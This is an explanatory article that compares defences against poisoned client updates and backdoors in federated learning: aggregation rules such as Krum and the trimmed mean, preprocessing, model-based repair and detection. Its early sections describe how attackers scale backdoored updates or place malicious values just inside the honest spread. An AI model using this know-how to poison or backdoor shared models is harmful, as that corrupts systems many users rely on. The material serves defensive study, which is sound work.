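# Defences against poisoned updates in federated learning: aggregation rules, preprocessing, model-based methods and detection compared

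## Federated learning and the problem of poisoned updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the resulting changes to a central computer, which merges them into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced and named the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind data such as typed messages and personal photos, which are useful for training but too private to collect. Google later used federated learning for next-word prediction in Gboard, its Android keyboard, and Apple used it for speech recognition in Siri. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that other groups have trained models on medical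 records from several hospitals and on payment data from several banks.

The operator of a federated learning system cannot see the participants' data and usually cannot check that they did the training at all, so anyone who controls a participating device can send back whatever numbers they like. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, which change how the updates are merged, clean them beforehand, alter or repair the model, or try to identify the malicious participants.

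### One round of training

The participants are called clients, the central computer is the server, and the change that a client sends is its update. Training runs in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients that are available. A phone may qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
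2. The chosen clients download the current model and a training program.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data. The new parameters minus the old ones are its update.
4. The server combines the updates into a single change.
5. The server applies that change to the shared model, and the next round begins.

For training on phones, Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds. Daly and colleagues describe a Japanese-language Gboard model that took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round.

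Most of what follows turns on step 4. The function that the server uses there is the aggregation rule, and the default is the weighted mean of McMahan and colleagues, known as federated averaging or FedAvg. Write w for the current parameters, Δₖ for the update of client k, mₖ for the number of training examples that client k holds, and m for the total over all clients in the round. Then

new w = w + Σₖ (mₖ / m) · Δₖ

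A client with 300 examples counts three times as much in the average as a client with 100. Averaging neural networks doesn't work in general. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognising networks on separate samples of 600 images each. The average of the two networks performed badly when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. In federated learning, every client starts the round from the same shared model, which is the case where averaging worked.

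### Data poisoning, model poisoning and backdoors

An attacker who controls a client can interfere in two places. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the client's training data and lets the training program run as usual. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) gives the example of relabelling every handwritten 1 as a 7. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues found that mislabelled data from even a small percentage of participants can cut accuracy substantially, mainly for the classes under attack.

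In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly. For example, a hacked phone can ignore its owner's messages and return numbers that the attacker computed elsewhere. Since poisoned data also produces an update, an attacker who can send any update can do everything a data poisoner can, and often much more. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) measured the difference on a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. Making the model give the attacker's answer half the time on the chosen inputs took 400 malicious participants with data poisoning and 8 with model poisoning.

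Google's newest Gboard system, which Daly and colleagues built for privacy and speed, may also block the stronger attack, forging updates. Phones upload encrypted training data once, and secure hardware on Google's side does all the training, so phones no longer send updates. A hacked phone could presumably still upload false data.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on all inputs, so the keyboard's suggestions become useless for everyone. A backdoor leaves the keyboard working normally, except that it completes certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted backdoors of this kind, and also made an image classifier label cars with a racing stripe as birds while it handled other pictures as before. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, gives a more worrying example, in which a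 self-driving car mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign has a particular sticker on it.

Researchers use these terms differently. Avent and colleagues use "targeted attack" and "backdoor" as synonyms, while Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, treat backdoors as one kind of targeted attack. Making a model read 1s as 7s falls somewhere in between, since it affects a whole class of inputs without any hidden trigger. Khan and colleagues also call targeted attacks much weaker than untargeted ones because they affect fewer inputs. The number of affected inputs is a fair measure of how much of the model breaks but a poor guide to harm, since a targeted attack on the self-driving car might be more dangerous to a passenger than an untargeted one.

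### Why the mean is fragile

Suppose that the model has a single parameter and that five clients with equal weights send the updates 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −20. Each of the four honest updates would raise the parameter by about 1. The mean of all five is −16 / 5 = −3.2, so the one poisoned update makes the parameter fall by more than three times as much as it should have risen.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client can make any weighted mean equal any value it chooses. (In this literature, a Byzantine client is one that may send anything, whether through malice or a fault.) With n clients of equal weight, an attacker who wants the mean to be U sends n·U minus the sum of everyone else's updates. In the example, the others sum to 4.0, so the attacker gets a mean of −3.2 by sending 5 × (−3.2) − 4.0 = −20,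 and would get +7 by sending 31. The same calculation works for each of the millions of parameters in a real model. Changing the weights does not prevent the attack unless the server already knows which client is malicious and sets its weight to zero.

An attacker must know the other updates to hit U exactly, but not to come close. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had the attacker train a backdoored model and then scale up its update so that it survived the averaging. One attacker, selected in one round, brought the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor.

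FedAvg's weights may give the attacker another way to influence the model. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a scheme in which each client reports its own number of examples, so a dishonest client could overstate it. Many experiments avoid this problem by weighting all clients equally.

Anyone looking at the five numbers would throw out the −20. But attackers can anticipate this, and whether a server can still detect them depends on the circumstances.

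### What a defence has to assume

The number of malicious clients matters most, but its effect depends on the type of system. In cross-device training, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or sensors, and the server draws a small fraction of them for each round. In cross-silo training, the clients are up to about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round. A single malicious client may be insignificant among millions of phones, but among ten hospitals it supplies a tenth of the updates in every round. Cross-device systems also tend to draw a fresh sample of clients each round and keep no client identities, so a defence that relies on a client's past behaviour may have no history to use.

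In each round, the server combines updates from n clients, of which f are malicious. If the server samples clients at random, f varies between rounds. For example, if 1% of a large population is malicious and the server draws 100 clients, a round has one malicious client on average, but about 37% of rounds have none and some have several. Of the 17 defences that Zhang and colleagues compare, all but one require the malicious clients to be a minority, and some set a stricter limit. Four also need an upper bound on f before they can run, which is hard for an operator to supply without knowing which clients are malicious. Khan and colleagues report that experimenters commonly set the malicious share at 20%, though an attacker may not be able to control that much of a real system.

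The server sends the current model to every client it selects, so an attacker who controls a selected client has the model. Studies differ in whether they assume the attacker also knows the aggregation rule and the honest clients' updates. Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker knows both, as one should in a worst-case proof. Khan and colleagues do the same in most of their experiments, but withhold the honest updates in some. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces is called adaptive, and it can be much subtler than sending −20. Zhang and colleagues describe one that estimates the mean and spread of the honest updates for each parameter, then places the malicious values just far enough from the mean to do harm while still looking ordinary.

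An attacker has more room for this when honest clients differ more. If clients received training examples at random, each would hold a fair sample of the whole, and the data would be independent and identically distributed (IID). Real clients hold their own data, which are non-IID because a teenager and a solicitor type different messages, and two hospitals see different patients. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how client data affect training, explains that non-IID data pull the clients' updates in different directions. *GShield* (2025), which proposes a detection method, identifies this natural variation among honest updates as a particular difficulty for defenders.

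To see why, suppose the honest updates in the five-client example are instead 3.0, −1.0, 0.5 and 1.5. Their mean is still 1.0, but an attacker can now send −2.0 without standing out much, which lowers the overall mean to 0.4. A server that discarded everything far from the middle might well discard the honest 3.0 too. Yet ten of the 17 defences in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues assume IID data, which is convenient for proofs but poorly describes the setting for which McMahan and colleagues designed federated learning.

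Some defences give the server a small clean dataset, known as a root dataset. The server can train on it and compare each client's update with the result. It then doesn't need an honest majority, because it no longer judges the clients only against each other. But the root dataset has to resemble the clients' data, and operators choose federated learning because they can't collect that data. Of the 17 defences, only FLTrust relies on clean data at the server.

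### Secure aggregation

All of this assumes that the server can inspect individual updates. In privacy-conscious systems it often can't, because an update can reveal private data. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that in common designs for a keyboard model, some parameters change only if the user typed a particular word. The non-zero entries of one phone's update would then reveal which words its owner had recently typed. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic methods that let the server learn only the sum of the updates, which is all it needs.

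Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C hold 4, 7 and 2. A and B agree on 10, A and C on 5, and B and C on 8, and the client with the earlier letter adds each time. A sends 4 + 10 + 5 = 19, B sends 7 − 10 + 8 = 5, and C sends 2 − 5 − 8 = −11. Each number is useless to the server individually, but their sum is 13, the same as 4 + 7 + 2, because every mask is added once and subtracted once. The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that a masked value looks completely random. Clients also share encrypted pieces of their secrets in advance, so that if a phone loses its connection halfway, the remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks. The protocol still works when up to a third of the clients drop out.

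None of this stops poisoning. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) notes that one such protocol stays secure even if an adversary controls up to a third of the devices, but "secure" here means that the other clients' privacy is protected. The adversary's devices can still add any values to the sum. In the five-client example, the server would receive the total, −16, and never see the −20.

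Secure aggregation, at least in its plain form, therefore rules out any defence that compares updates. Avent and colleagues describe this as a tension between privacy and robustness, because the protocols compute sums while many robust aggregation rules need other operations. They noted that it was unclear in general which rules could run on such a protocol. An operator may have to choose between hiding honest clients' updates from the server and letting the server check for poisoned ones.

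### How researchers score a defence

Two measures describe the finished model. Accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs, such as images with the trigger, for which the model gives the attacker's answer. Accuracy is the main measure for untargeted attacks. Backdoor attacks require both measures because a successful backdoor does not change accuracy.

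Accuracy and attack success rate can each mislead on their own. If a defence reduces a ten-class image model to random guessing, the attack success rate will be around 10%, which would look excellent in a table that left out accuracy. The model's performance with a defence running and no attack also matters, because any loss caused by the defence would affect every round. Nguyen and colleagues therefore list performance with and without an attack for each defence they review.

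Defences that single out clients are also evaluated by two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of honest clients flagged as malicious, and the false negative rate is the share of malicious clients missed. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and a detector flags 25, 15 of them correctly. It misses 5 of the 20 malicious clients, so its false negative rate is 25%, and it wrongly flags 10 of the 80 honest clients, so its false positive rate is 12.5%.

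A detector with a low false positive rate can still flag many honest participants when attackers are rare. In a round of 5,000 phones with five malicious ones, a detector that catches all five and has a 1% false positive rate flags about 55 phones, of which 50 are honest. With non-IID data, those 50 are unlikely to be a random selection. Avent and colleagues warn that a defence can mistake users with unusual data for noise, and a keyboard model trained without their updates will learn less about how they write.

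## How surveys sort the defences

Researchers have published classifications of these defences since at least 2021, and they still disagree about the groups. For example, one survey puts two well-known defences, Krum and the trimmed mean, in different phases of training, while another puts both in the same phase. The surveys usually describe the same mathematics but group the defences differently. Some of the distinctions matter, though, because they reflect what the server must be able to see.

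### Four families

Defences can be grouped into four families by what they act on. Other groupings are also in use, and no published survey appears to use exactly these four families, though each has a counterpart in some survey.

An aggregation-rule defence replaces the weighted mean with a function that a minority of extreme updates cannot move far. Blanchard and colleagues' Krum picks the single update closest to its neighbours. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. The server needs access to each update in the round separately, but it needs no records of earlier rounds and no data of its own.

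A preprocessing defence cleans, limits or transforms the data or the updates before the aggregation rule runs. Norm clipping, for example, shrinks any update whose length (its norm) exceeds a limit. The server can clip each update without comparing it with those from other clients. Only the clients can clean the training data, and a malicious client can skip the cleaning.

Model-based defences, the most mixed family, change the training procedure, or repair, smooth or retrain the model afterwards. Ditto changes the training on each client to give it a personal model that can differ from a poisoned shared one. CRFL limits the size of the shared model's parameters and adds noise to them, so that small changes to the parameters don't change its predictions. FedRecover rebuilds a poisoned model from records of its training. CRFL needs only the shared model, which the server has even under secure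 aggregation, whereas FedRecover needs a stored copy of the clients' updates from every round.

A detection defence scores updates or clients for signs of malice and removes or down-weights the suspicious ones. FLTrust scores each update by its similarity to one that the server computes on a root dataset. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and flags clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. Detection defences require the server to see individual updates, usually with a record of who sent them, and often to have clean data or past updates as well.

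Aggregation rules and detection are the hardest categories to tell apart, because both can leave updates out. The difference is whether leaving out an update marks its sender as a suspect. In a round with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the aggregation rule Krum uses one update and ignores 99. At least 79 of those come from honest clients, so being ignored is not a sign that a client is malicious. FLDetector, a detection method, outputs a list of clients suspected of being malicious.

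### Judging the updates or combining them

The simplest published schemes divide defences into two classes. *Federated Learning* (2021), a paper on medical applications, separated robust aggregation, meant to train a good model even when malicious clients take part, from anomaly detection, meant to find those clients and exclude their updates. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, made nearly the same distinction between methods that aggregate updates and methods that evaluate them.

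Wang and colleagues then split the aggregation methods in two. Statistical methods, such as Krum and the trimmed mean, work directly on the numbers in the updates. Criteria-based methods evaluate each update and weight it by the resulting score, such as trust or reliability. FLTrust therefore appears in both main classes, as an evaluation method because it computes a trust score and as an aggregation method because it uses that score as a weight. Discarding an update counts as giving it a weight of zero, so almost any detector becomes an aggregation method once the server acts on its results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation and aggregation are "usually used jointly", and their classes look more like two steps of one process than two kinds of defence.

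In 2025, Zhang and colleagues kept the two-way split, calling the groups robust aggregation and outlier detection, and placed FLTrust in the second. They also sort their 17 defences by the attack each is meant to stop. Norm clipping falls in the data-poisoning group because its designers were concerned with backdoors. But clipping shortens a long update whether the attacker tampered with the data or set the update's values directly, so this sorting is a better guide to why a defence was designed than to which attacks it can stop.

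*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Sagar, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds a third class, perturbation, to anomaly detection and robust aggregation. Perturbation defences inject noise, and the survey includes among them clipping with added noise and FLAME, which combines clustering, clipping and noise. It discusses FLDetector under robust aggregation, although FLDetector's purpose is to find malicious clients. The survey separates the two classes on the grounds that robust aggregation works during training, in contrast to anomaly detection. That distinction is hard to maintain, since the survey's first example of anomaly detection, the method of Tolpegin and colleagues, also collects parameters every round and limits suspected clients' part in training.

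eCampusOntario's *Defences for Federated Learning*, a section of an open textbook, has three different classes: robust aggregation, training protocols and post-training measures. Training protocols and post-training measures together cover roughly what the model-based family covers. Detection gets no class of its own, because the textbook treats identifying and down-weighting bad updates as a type of robust aggregation.

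### Before, during or after aggregation

Other surveys sort defences by when they act. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) divides them into those that act before, during and after the server's aggregation. It places Krum and detectors such as FLDetector in the "before" group and the trimmed mean in the "during" group. The "after" group consists of pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, and unlearning, which tries to erase what malicious clients contributed.

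Khan and colleagues classify both Krum and the trimmed mean as defences applied before aggregation. *A Survey of Security Strategies in Federated Learning* (2024) introduces the same three phases but arranges its chapters by how the defences work. It groups Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust under Byzantine-robust aggregation.

These surveys use the word "aggregation" for different things. In the earlier example, five clients send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −20. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values discards 1.1 and −20 and averages the other three, which gives about 0.97. Khan and colleagues use "aggregation" only for the final averaging, so the trimming and anything else done to the updates beforehand count as pre-aggregation. Under this definition, Krum filters out all the updates but one before aggregation, and averaging the remaining update leaves it unchanged.

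*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* describes Krum as a way to exclude anomalous updates, and so lists it under "before". It describes the trimmed mean as a substitute for the ordinary mean, and so lists it under "during". Both defences are aggregation rules if that term means the entire function from n updates to one change, as it does in the four-family grouping. The result is 0.97 under all of these descriptions.

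The labels can still mislead operators. The 2023 survey says its "during" group preserves privacy, but the trimmed mean, like Krum, compares individual updates. An operator who took "in-aggregation" to mean "works with secure aggregation" would therefore choose a defence that can't run on the plain secure aggregation protocol.

Surveys also use "post-aggregation" in different ways. Khan and colleagues include FLCert, which builds several models from different groups of clients and takes a vote among them, and two rules that compare the model's error or loss with and without a given update. These rules help the server decide which updates to keep, but it has to combine updates before it can make the comparison. Khan and colleagues call repairs made after training "post-training", while *A Survey of Security Strategies in Federated Learning* calls them "post-aggregation".

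### Three labels for each defence

Khan and colleagues avoid some of these problems by giving a defence up to three labels. They call their scheme the first dedicated to defences in federated learning. That claim is overstated, given the surveys of 2022 and 2023, but the scheme is the most useful of those covered here for choosing a defence.

One label describes whether the server filters, re-weights or modifies the updates. Filtering includes both the trimmed mean, which removes individual values, and Krum, which removes whole updates. FLTrust re-weights updates, and norm clipping modifies them.

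Another label describes what information the server has about the clients' data and updates. The server may have no data, as with the trimmed mean, or a small dataset of its own, as with FLTrust. It may receive full updates or only a condensed form, as in Cronus, where clients send their models' predictions instead of parameters.

The last label records when the defence acts, which can be during local training on the client (as with Ditto), before aggregation, after aggregation, or after training has ended (as with FedRecover).

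The knowledge label probably matters most to an operator, because what the server can see is usually fixed before anyone chooses a defence. It also separates defences that otherwise look similar. The trimmed mean and FLDetector both filter updates before aggregation, but the trimmed mean uses only the current round, while FLDetector needs each client's updates from the last several rounds, which makes it poorly suited to training on phones. Khan and colleagues discuss this need for history, but their table of labels has no column for it.

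### Sorting by place, by stage and by evidence

*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) sorts defences by whether they run on the client, the server or the communication channel. It sensibly avoids sorting them by attack, since one defence often works against several kinds. But most defences run on the server, so the survey has to divide that group again. The subgroups include robust aggregation operators, anomaly detection, differential privacy (which clips the updates and adds noise) and changes to the learning rate, which sets how far each round moves the model. The operators include both norm clipping and Krum.

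*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by the stage at which they act. Its six groups are defences against tampering with training data, defences against malicious updates, defences against malicious servers, measures that protect the shared model, resistant aggregation, and cryptography. This scheme comes closest to having a category for preprocessing, which it places among the defences of training data. However, clipping and noise appear in several groups.

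The same survey also classifies aggregation methods separately, into twelve subgroups. One subgroup contains Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. The others include methods that skip out-of-date models, group similar clients, encrypt updates or record them on a blockchain. Many of these have little to do with poisoning, so a survey's count of "robust aggregation" methods may include some designed to handle slow phones or keep updates private from the server. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) has a broader scope. It covers more than 200 papers and divides the techniques into those that enhance security and those that preserve privacy.

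The other scheme from 2026 asks who could prove what after an attack. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026) has five categories: statistical detection, filtering by performance on test data, Byzantine-robust aggregation, cryptographic defences, and frameworks that keep evidence for later audits. It then adds four questions about accountability:

- How much of the training process can anyone observe?
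- Can an investigator trace the problem to a data sample, a client, a round or the server, or only to the federation as a whole?
- What records would prove it?
- Whom does the system have to trust?

This scheme separates defences that look similar in others. If a group of banks trained a model and one of them poisoned it, FLDetector might identify the bank. A trimmed mean might limit the damage equally well but leave no evidence about who caused it, since it drops values one parameter at a time and will also drop some from honest banks. According to the survey, audit records complement robustness but do not replace it. With a signed log, an auditor can trace a poisoned update to the client that sent it, but the model is still poisoned. The five categories also have no obvious place for model-based defences such as Ditto or FedRecover, although repairing the model would be the natural next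 step once an audit had identified the client responsible.

### Eight defences under four schemes

The table classifies eight defences by the four families and by three published schemes. A dash means the scheme's tables and text do not classify the defence.

| Defence | Four families | *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* | Khan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
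| Krum | Aggregation rule | Before aggregation | Filtering; pre-aggregation | Single statistic |
| Trimmed mean | Aggregation rule | During aggregation | Filtering; pre-aggregation | Single statistic |
| Norm clipping | Preprocessing | During aggregation (with noise) | Modification by clipping | Clipping |
| FLTrust | Detection | – | Re-weighting by similarity | Learning-based |
| FLAME | Detection, preprocessing and model-based | Before aggregation | – | Distance, clipping and single statistic |
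| Ditto | Model-based | – | Modification; local training | – |
| CRFL | Model-based | During aggregation | – | Clipping |
| FedRecover | Model-based | – | Modification; post-training | – |

FLTrust has a different kind of label in every column that includes it. It scores updates against a reference, rescales them all to the same length and takes a weighted average, so it could be classed as detection, preprocessing or aggregation. Detection seems the best fit because each client's weight depends on the score given to its individual update. If the score didn't reduce the weight of an update that pointed the wrong way, rescaling and averaging would do little against it.

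Zhang and colleagues give CRFL and norm clipping the same label because both clip, but they clip different things. Norm clipping shortens each client's update before the server combines the updates, so it needs access to individual updates. CRFL doesn't need this access because it limits the parameters of the shared model, whose predictions it later smooths with noise.

Khan and colleagues use "modification" even more broadly. They apply it both to Ditto, which runs on the clients during training, and to FedRecover, which runs mainly on the server after training has finished and the attackers have been found. Their scheme separates the two only by its label for timing. Both defences have dashes under the other two schemes, possibly because one survey covers backdoors and the other tests defences that work during training.

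### Defences that combine methods

FLAME is hard to classify in any scheme that gives each defence one label. It first clusters the updates and discards outliers, which is detection. It then clips the remaining updates, which is preprocessing, and adds noise to the combined model, which is a form of smoothing. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* classifies it by the clustering, while Sagar and colleagues classify it by the noise. Zhang and colleagues give it three labels, which is more informative, though less tidy.

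Surveys also classify Auror, an older defence, differently. Auror reduces each update to the few features that best tell clients apart, groups the clients by those features and keeps the majority group. Khan and colleagues file it under distillation because of the reduction. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* files it under anomaly detection because of the grouping, but acknowledges that some defences combine two categories and were placed in whichever seemed to fit best.

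FedRecover is a different kind of hybrid. According to Khan and colleagues, it relies on a separate detector to find the malicious clients before recovery starts, and uses the trimmed mean whenever it aggregates. Any test of FedRecover is therefore partly a test of the detector and the trimmed mean. If recovery fails, the cause may be a poor estimate of the clean model or an attacker the detector missed.

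Agbemenu, Tchao and colleagues, who reviewed 140 studies of federated learning on small connected devices, sort defences by how they combine methods, into standalone, hybrid and multi-combined classes. This gives every hybrid a place, and the class gives some indication of whether a cheap sensor can run it. But a detector with clipping falls into the same class as an aggregation rule with noise, even though the two need different information and can fail for different reasons.

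Hybrids are likely to become more common. Raj and colleagues recommend carefully chosen combinations over any single mechanism for real deployments. But hybrids make families of defences harder to compare, because it is unclear which part stopped an attack. If FLAME keeps a backdoor out, the clustering may have removed the malicious updates, or it may have missed them and the clipping may have made them too weak to matter. Finding out requires an experiment that switches off one part at a time, which a single entry in a survey's table doesn't include.

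BaFFLe is hard to classify. Each round, a group of clients tests the new shared model on private data and votes on whether someone has planted a backdoor. *A Survey of Security Strategies in Federated Learning* puts it under "detect and remove", Sagar and colleagues put it under robust aggregation, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* puts it in the "during" group. It doesn't fit cleanly into the four-family grouping either, because it detects attacks by testing the whole model and rejects the round's result without identifying the client responsible.

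### How many defences each group contains

Four of the surveys list their defences by group clearly enough to count.

| Survey | Defences listed in each group |
|---|---|
| *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* | 6 before aggregation, 8 during, 2 after |
| Khan and colleagues | 7 filter updates, 5 re-weight them, 6 modify them |
| Zhang and colleagues | 11 against model poisoning, 6 against data poisoning |
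| Raj and colleagues | 5 protect training data, 21 counter malicious updates, 7 protect the shared model, 12 counter malicious servers, 10 use cryptography |

The numbers for Khan and colleagues cover only the works their table gives as examples, not all 50 papers whose experiments they examined. Raj and colleagues list two works in two groups each. They give no separate count for aggregation and instead refer back to their other classification.

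Re-sorting the lists by the four families makes them easier to compare, though a few placements are debatable. The 17 defences of Zhang and colleagues include about seven detection defences, six aggregation rules, three preprocessing defences and one model-based defence, CRFL. The 16 in the backdoor survey's table include about six detection defences, five model-based defences, three preprocessing defences and one aggregation rule, with BaFFLe unplaced. Both lists cover detection well, but model-based defences make up nearly a third of the backdoor survey's list and only one of Zhang and colleagues' 17.

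That difference probably comes from the choice of papers. Someone who writes about backdoors will include pruning and unlearning, because those methods try to remove a backdoor already in the model. Defences are easier to benchmark if they all act at the same point in training, which favours aggregation rules and detectors. The results of the 17-defence benchmark therefore provide very little evidence about model-based defences as a family.

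The choice of which defences to include in a survey also affects claims about gaps. Khan and colleagues found only one post-training defence, FedRecover, and reasonably suggested that researchers explore more of them. But pruning and unlearning, both in the 2023 survey, also try to repair an already poisoned model. Two or three methods is still few, but the gap is smaller than it appears from one survey alone. Khan and colleagues also say that most defences use metric-based processing, in which the server computes a score for each update and filters by it. Only four of the 18 works in their table carry that label, so they may be using the phrase more loosely in the text.

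The surveys differ in how their papers were selected. Raj and colleagues searched work from 2017 to 2026 and favoured influential venues and highly cited papers, which will tend to leave out recent defences. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* started from about 120 papers and applied no formal quality score. A large group of defences in such a survey shows that many papers have studied the approach, not that it works.

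### Why the ratings are hard to compare

Many surveys also rate the defences, in columns for advantages and drawbacks or with words such as "high" and "robust". Some survey authors, including Sagar and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, run their own experiments. Most ratings, however, summarise results from separate papers that used different data, attacks and numbers of malicious clients.

The 2023 survey's table of backdoor defences gives an attack success rate for only nine of the 16. It lists 0% for FLAME and 13% for pruning, but these rates aren't directly comparable because the experiments used different tasks and different shares of malicious clients. The share was up to nearly half for FLAME, up to 10% for pruning and only 3.33% for another defence in the table. The survey concludes that the many assumptions make a fair comparison difficult.

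The surveys' verbal ratings are also unreliable. Raj and colleagues list "Effective under non-IID settings" among the advantages of statistical rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean. Sagar and colleagues write that most such methods assume IID data and therefore fail against current attacks when the data are non-IID. Zhang and colleagues also record an assumption of IID data for both rules. The disagreement may be one of degree, since Raj and colleagues add that the rules may struggle when clients differ extremely, but the surveys share no measure of how non-IID the data were that could settle this. The table in Raj and colleagues' survey also credits quantum secure aggregation with "High resilience against attacks", while noting that it needs specialised hardware and is at an early stage. That rating is not comparable to a "high" rating for a rule that researchers have attacked for years.

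A rating may also come from the developers of a competing defence. Wang and colleagues say that the trimmed mean and the median do not guarantee accuracy and robustness well, citing only the paper that introduced FLTrust. The claim may be right, but FLTrust's developers had a reason to choose tests on which older rules did badly.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* contains small errors that matter more if other authors copy them. It calls the defence RFA a geometric mean in one place and a geometric median in another. RFA uses the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. A geometric mean multiplies values together, which makes little sense for updates because their values are often negative. The survey also says that BaFFLe works with secure aggregation, but its table marks BaFFLe as needing access to individual updates.

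The treatment of FLAME has more serious consequences. The survey's table lists the share of malicious clients for FLAME as below 50%, and Zhang and colleagues likewise require an honest majority. Both entries read naturally as upper limits. According to the survey's text, though, FLAME and similar defences can detect malicious clients only when a large share of clients are malicious. If so, FLAME may not work at all for an operator who expects one attacker among a thousand phones, even though that is far below 50%.

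## What has been proved about aggregation rules

A proof about an aggregation rule covers every update a malicious client could send, including those from adaptive attacks not yet invented, provided its assumptions hold, whereas an experiment covers only the attacks that were tested. Researchers have proved something about each of the seven rules below. However, the proofs often assume conditions far from those of a real federated system, and most concern whether training converges, which is only part of what an operator needs to know.

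### How the rules work

Here, Δᵢ is client i's update, Δᵢⱼ is its value for parameter j, d is the number of parameters, and R is the output of the aggregation rule.

The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately and takes the middle value:

Rⱼ = median(Δ₁ⱼ, …, Δₙⱼ)

For the trimmed mean, the server chooses how many values, b, to drop from each end, where b is at least f:

Rⱼ = (sum of the remaining values) / (n − 2b)

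The five updates from the earlier example, in ascending order, are −20, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so the median is 1.0. With f = 1, the trimmed mean is about 0.97, as before.

Krum compares whole updates. It gives each one a score and returns the update with the lowest:

score(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δₖ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates Δₖ closest to Δᵢ

Here ‖Δᵢ − Δₖ‖ is the distance between two updates. In the example, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. Each update of 1.0 scores 0² + 0.1² = 0.01, while 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02 each and −20 scores about 878, so Krum returns 1.0.

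Blanchard and colleagues showed that two malicious clients can defeat a rule that chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One client sends an extreme value that drags the average of all the updates far away, and the other sends exactly that average. The average minimises the total squared distance, so the server picks the second client's update. Krum avoids this problem by ignoring distant updates when it computes a score.

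Multi-Krum averages the q updates with the lowest scores, so it discards less of the honest clients' work than Krum does. With q = 4, it also returns 1.0 in the example. Blanchard and colleagues' original version selects the updates one at a time, running Krum again on the rest after each selection. Later researchers usually analyse a version that computes the scores only once.

Bulyan, introduced in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), addresses a weakness of rules that judge an update by its total distance from others. If a model has a million parameters and each honest value differs from the honest mean by about 0.01, two honest updates are about 14 apart, because the small differences add up. An attacker can send the honest mean with one parameter changed by 10, a thousand times the normal variation, and still be no farther from the honest updates than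 they are from each other. Bulyan first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median, which excludes the attacker's changed value.

In symbols, the geometric median is

R = the v that minimises Σₖ pₖ · ‖v − Δₖ‖

The weight pₖ is usually client k's share of the data. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) bases its method, RFA, on the geometric median. With a single parameter and equal weights, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so it is 1.0 in the example.

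Centred clipping starts from a guess v, such as the previous round's result, and limits how far each client can pull it:

new v = v + (1/n) · Σₖ (Δₖ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖Δₖ − v‖)

The server can repeat this step several times. If the previous result was 0.9 and the limit τ is 0.5, the honest clients in the example pull by 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, and the malicious client's pull of −20.9 shrinks to −0.5. The new value is 0.9 − 0.1 / 5 = 0.88. The attacker can still shift the result, but by at most τ / n per step.

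The table shows the results and the limits on f, with the largest f that each limit allows among ten equally weighted clients.

| Rule | Result in the example | Limit on f | Largest f among 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.0 | Less than n/2, with a margin | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | Less than n/2 | 4 |
| Krum, original proof | 1.0 | 2f + 2 < n | 3 |
| Multi-Krum, scored once | 1.0 | Less than n/2 | 4 |
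| Bulyan | Needs at least 7 clients | 4f + 3 ≤ n | 1 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | Less than half the total weight | 4 |
| Centred clipping | 0.88 | A small minority | – |

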